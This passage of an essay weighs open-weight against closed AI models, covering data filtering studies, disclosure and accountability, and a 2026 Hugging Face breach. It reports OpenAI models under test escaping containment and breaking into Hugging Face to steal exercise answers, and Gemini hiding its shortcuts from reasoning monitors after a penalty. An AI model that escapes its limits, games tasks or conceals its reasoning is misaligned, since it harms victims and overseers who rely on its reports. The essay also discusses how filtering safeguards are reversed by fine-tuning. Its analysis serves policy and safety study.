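- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such material, helped with this. No combination of safeguards held against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.
- Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as a readiness to write abusive text.
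- The models were small, weaker than other open models of their size, and had no training as chatbots. Multiple-choice questions are also a long way from making a weapon.
- Ten thousand steps is "not a very large amount". Anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands.

In response to the last problem, the team argues that good data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be even harder to produce. In a University of Oxford statement, Casper went further, saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper doesn't support this, since it reports only that the model resisted a certain amount of training.

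The project also needed more than open weights, because comparing filtered and unfiltered models required the team to control the training data and train each model from the beginning. The team published the models and code but, despite EleutherAI's strong support for openness, withheld the filtered-out text as a precaution.

### Later tests of filtering

Other researchers have since tested how durable filtering is. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that read protein sequences instead of text. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

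The filtering worked as intended, especially in larger models. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. As model size increased, the filtered models improved almost as much as unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about 36% as much on viral ones. Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored nearly all the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing, but fine-tuning even the largest cost no more than about $80. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

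That condition matters because the missing protein data was easy to find in a public database, whereas nobody has published an organized collection of texts on making weapons. The study shows that computing costs will not protect a filtered model, but a lack of data still might, as O'Brien and colleagues hope.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to strengthen the safeguard, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Besides filtering out this knowledge, the researchers repeatedly adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting medical text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model as they did with filtering alone. That would be a real obstacle if data is scarce. If it isn't, even 20 times $100 is only $2,000, though the two experiments differ so much that this is at best a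 rough guide.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still ranks filtering among the most durable defences. It recommends using filtering alongside other defences, partly because researchers don't yet know which training texts give a model which abilities.

When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several large developers had said that they filtered their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked. Kyle O'Brien later wrote that the encouraging results were difficult to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and called for "public and fully transparent research" on the question (O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*). Outsiders can't judge a safeguard that works by removing data unless the developer explains what it removed. This may be the best argument for openness in the dispute, though a developer could give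 that explanation without releasing the weights.

### Biderman's view in 2026

Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, said in an August 2026 interview on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that if the goal were to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should be developing frontier models, "just full stop". She was surprised by how fast AI had recently advanced, and thought the way to a safer world was to make AI systems "less agentic", or less able to pursue goals on their own.

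She was more hopeful about computer security. *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* quotes her as seeing no reason to believe that, in the long run, wide access to AI will help attackers more than defenders. She added that giving defenders the technology has been shown, on average, to make the world more secure.

This argument differs from the one in the 2021 post, which was that keeping models away from dangerous people was futile. It is more convincing for software than for biology. A company can fix a flaw in its software within days of finding it, but making a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes far longer. Defenders can also use AI through an API, so the argument supports open weights only where defenders need to alter a model, run it privately or avoid depending on its developer.

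## The argument that openness makes AI companies accountable

A company that keeps its model private controls most of the evidence about it. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman raised this complaint at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings with outside experts in 2023. She told the senators not to let companies deploy AI widely if only the companies and auditors they had approved could examine it.

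### Biderman's statement to the Senate

Several of Biderman's examples concern training data. Anyone can search the text that EleutherAI's models learned from, so writers can find out whether it includes their work. Researchers can check whether a model composed a passage or repeated one from its training, and can look for prejudice in the training text. Outsiders can't do any of this with a closed model. They can still ask it questions, but Biderman said companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits.

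Test scores are also hard to check. Different papers sometimes report different scores for the same model on the same test, and readers can't tell why unless they see how each team ran the test. Biderman wanted developers to publish their evaluation code, experimental set-up and training data. The training data matters because it may contain the test questions, and a model can then score well just by memorizing the answers.

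She headed another passage "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden". She argued that the filters on commercial models are easy to get round and do more to make the models look safe than to make them safe. The statement links to a news report that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, was adding "black" or "female" to some users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's own biases in place. The example also slightly weakens her argument, because the public learned of the change without having the weights.

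What an outsider needs depends on the claim:

| A company's claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| It did not train the model on a certain book | The training data |
| The model scored 90% on a test | The evaluation code and settings, a way to run the model, and the training data to rule out leaked questions |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Permission to attack it through an API, or the weights |
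| A new training method made the model more honest | The method, and versions of the model trained with and without it |

Weights alone are enough only for testing refusals. Most open-weight models therefore fail Biderman's standard too, since so few come with their data.

Biderman went too far when she called questions about reliability and control "very easy to answer" for open models. Searching the data shows what a model was trained on, but not why it gave a particular answer. Developers also can't always publish their data. BigScience could offer fewer than half of its datasets for download. Biderman acknowledged this problem, saying that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but was afraid to because the law was unclear. She most wanted the senators to remember the need for clear rules on copyright and AI training.

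### Publishing methods without weights

Large laboratories that keep their weights private still publish some accounts of how they train their models. Two from 2026 give an idea of how much outsiders can do with such accounts.

Models like Gemini write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning during one training run. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but this did not mean it took fewer, because it more often took them without saying so. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

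Other researchers can use this lesson without Gemini's weights. A university group could apply a similar penalty to a small open-weight model and see whether it also started hiding its shortcuts. That would test the general idea, but it wouldn't confirm Google's own result, which comes from a private training run. To check that result, an outsider would need not just the finished weights but the model from before and after the mistake, as well as the tasks on which Google counted the shortcuts. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to provoke it. Outsiders could check that with the finished weights and the tests, but without them they have to rely on Google's report.

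Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues, describes a successful training method and examines which kinds of training carry over to unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. It also helped to train them on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

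Anyone with an open-weight model and some computing power can try the same comparison. They could train one copy to give advice and another on cases like the test, then evaluate both in a situation that neither was trained on. But they can't confirm that the method worked on Claude. Since Anthropic experimented on older models, the results are also weak evidence about the versions now on sale.

The failure of direct training supports Biderman's complaint about test scores. A company could train a model on cases resembling a well-known test and report an excellent score, even if the model behaved no better elsewhere. Outsiders would need to see the training data or run their own tests to detect this.

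Publishing methods lets other scientists test a laboratory's ideas. Customers and regulators usually want to know about a particular product, and a published method is not much use for that. The laboratory also chooses what to publish. Google deserves credit for describing an embarrassing mistake, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it left out others.

### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

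Hugging Face has its own reason to care about what laboratories disclose. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, France's foreign minister, Barrot (2026), says that between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models under test got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their exercise.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible for the attack. To work out quickly what had happened, the company's staff gave their log of the attack, which held more than 17,000 events, to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The staff first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The work meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests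 because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attack data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, never left the company. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

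### What Delangue concluded from it

In an interview on 2 August, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later drew the much broader conclusion that concentrating everything behind closed doors in a few organisations "doesn't work". The models that attacked his company were unreleased, so withholding them had not prevented the harm. He said open models were the only way for defenders to protect themselves.

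Delangue made the argument at the UN Security Council on 23 September. France had called the meeting, the council's 10,228th (Goodtech, 2026, *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »*), and had also summoned the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he told the council (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). By asymmetry he meant that attackers can have stronger AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries hold far more of it than anyone else. Solaiman had listed concentrated power as one drawback of closed systems, but Delangue treated it as the main danger.

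The July episode supports the case for publishing weights. Hugging Face needed a model that it could run privately and that no provider could block. Delangue told CBS News that the company had used a version of GLM-5.2 modified by NVIDIA, which NVIDIA could make because Z.ai had released the weights. But Hugging Face could have done the same work even if Z.ai had kept its training methods and data secret, so the episode does little to support the wider case for open research.

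GLM-5.2 saved Hugging Face days of work on an investigation, which is valuable but doesn't show that open models are the only way to defend a company. Providers of closed models could deal with the refusals by giving verified security teams accounts with looser filters. Those teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company, so the privacy argument for running models locally is more durable than the argument about refusals.

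The argument is weakest where it moves from the harm done by unreleased models to the case for more open ones. OpenAI failed to contain models it was testing, which shows that an unreleased model can do harm, but not that releasing it would be safer. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone could have used the same models to attack Hugging Face, or a company less able to cope with an attack. Attackers benefit as much as defenders from a model without a provider's filters. Hugging Face itself wrote in its July post that the attacker might have been using an unrestricted open-weight model.

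### Who answers for an open model

Because the models were OpenAI's, there was a company to hold responsible, and France could summon its chief executive to the Security Council. If a stranger had run a downloaded model, investigators might never have identified that person.

Open weights are also hard to govern after release. A CBS interviewer asked Delangue about a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down AI models that were too dangerous. Delangue replied that limiting progress or release was the wrong approach, and that more people should have access. Such an order could work on a company's own servers, but it could not recall copies from thousands of private computers. OpenAI gave much the same reason for keeping GPT-3 behind an API in 2020. This permanence also protects the researchers Biderman spoke for, because no company can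 suspend their access to a file they already have.

WIRED reported in July that Hugging Face had a problem with sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. Two days later, the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress (2026) wrote to Delangue to ask who was responsible for preventing misuse of the tools Hugging Face hosts. The committee named four candidates: Hugging Face, the person running the tool, the developer of the underlying model and any outside service provider. It also asked how a victim could report such images. One company might fill all four roles for a closed image generator, which makes it easier to know whom to blame.

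### Disclosure and inspection without publication

Delangue's best proposal is that companies disclose cyberattacks by AI agents and share the *agent traces*, the record of what engineers asked the agents to do and what steps the agents then took. Investigators could use the traces to tell whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake. The proposal doesn't require anyone to publish a model.

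There is good reason to make this compulsory. Delangue told the Security Council that similar incidents had happened at leading laboratories months before the one he disclosed. Stanciuc reported that OpenAI had since confirmed that its agents played a part in an earlier incident at RubyGems, a software distribution site. Barrot wrote that governments knew only about the incidents someone had told them about, and that it would be naive to assume there were no others.

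Full traces could be dangerous to publish, though, because they might contain working attack commands and stolen passwords, material that Hugging Face was glad to keep on its own machines. It would be safer to give the complete record to the victim and a regulator, and an edited one to the public.

Governments could treat models in a similar way, by giving vetted inspectors access to the weights, data and training records without publishing them. At the same UN meeting, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for licensing of the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). A licence could make inspection a condition of developing such a model. Inspectors could then examine models before release, including models like those that broke into Hugging Face. Publishing the weights of finished models would not reveal what happens during internal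 tests.

Biderman gave a reason to distrust access that depends on a company's goodwill. Several academics who had worked with Google on Baldur, an AI system for formal reasoning, lost access to it when the project ended. A legal right of inspection would remove much of this problem, because the company could not choose the inspectors or send them away. But the public would still rely on a small group of people. Thousands of outsiders who have a model's weights may notice things a few inspectors miss, and some will look into questions no government thought to ask.

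### The money on both sides

The people arguing about openness also have commercial interests in it. In July 2026 the argument in Washington was about Chinese open-weight models. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang told Axios that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Axios counted OpenAI and Anthropic, both NVIDIA customers, among the American laboratories lobbying to keep the Chinese models out. On 22 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened some Chinese firms with sanctions and trade restrictions. Late that month Huang and other technology chief executives signed a public letter urging the administration to support open models more, and Delangue cited it approvingly on CBS.

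Critics say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety campaigns could protect the companies' market position, as Axios noted in *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). The same suspicion applies to NVIDIA, which sells chips, and to Hugging Face, which has passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). These commercial interests do not make either side's argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to evidence that outsiders can check than to testimony from executives.

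In that July conversation, Delangue said the industry's future depended on competition, not consolidation. Less than two months later, Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to NVIDIA, an existing investor. About $11.9 billion of the price would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) reported that in October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA control a key distribution point for AI. On 4 December the companies still aimed to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 but needed regulators' approval.

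Delangue's warning about power in the hands of a few companies also applies to this sale. NVIDIA would own the site where much of the world finds its open models. If it broke its promise to keep the platform neutral, anyone who had downloaded a model could still run it and usually host it elsewhere. But moving 3 million models and their users to another site would be much harder.
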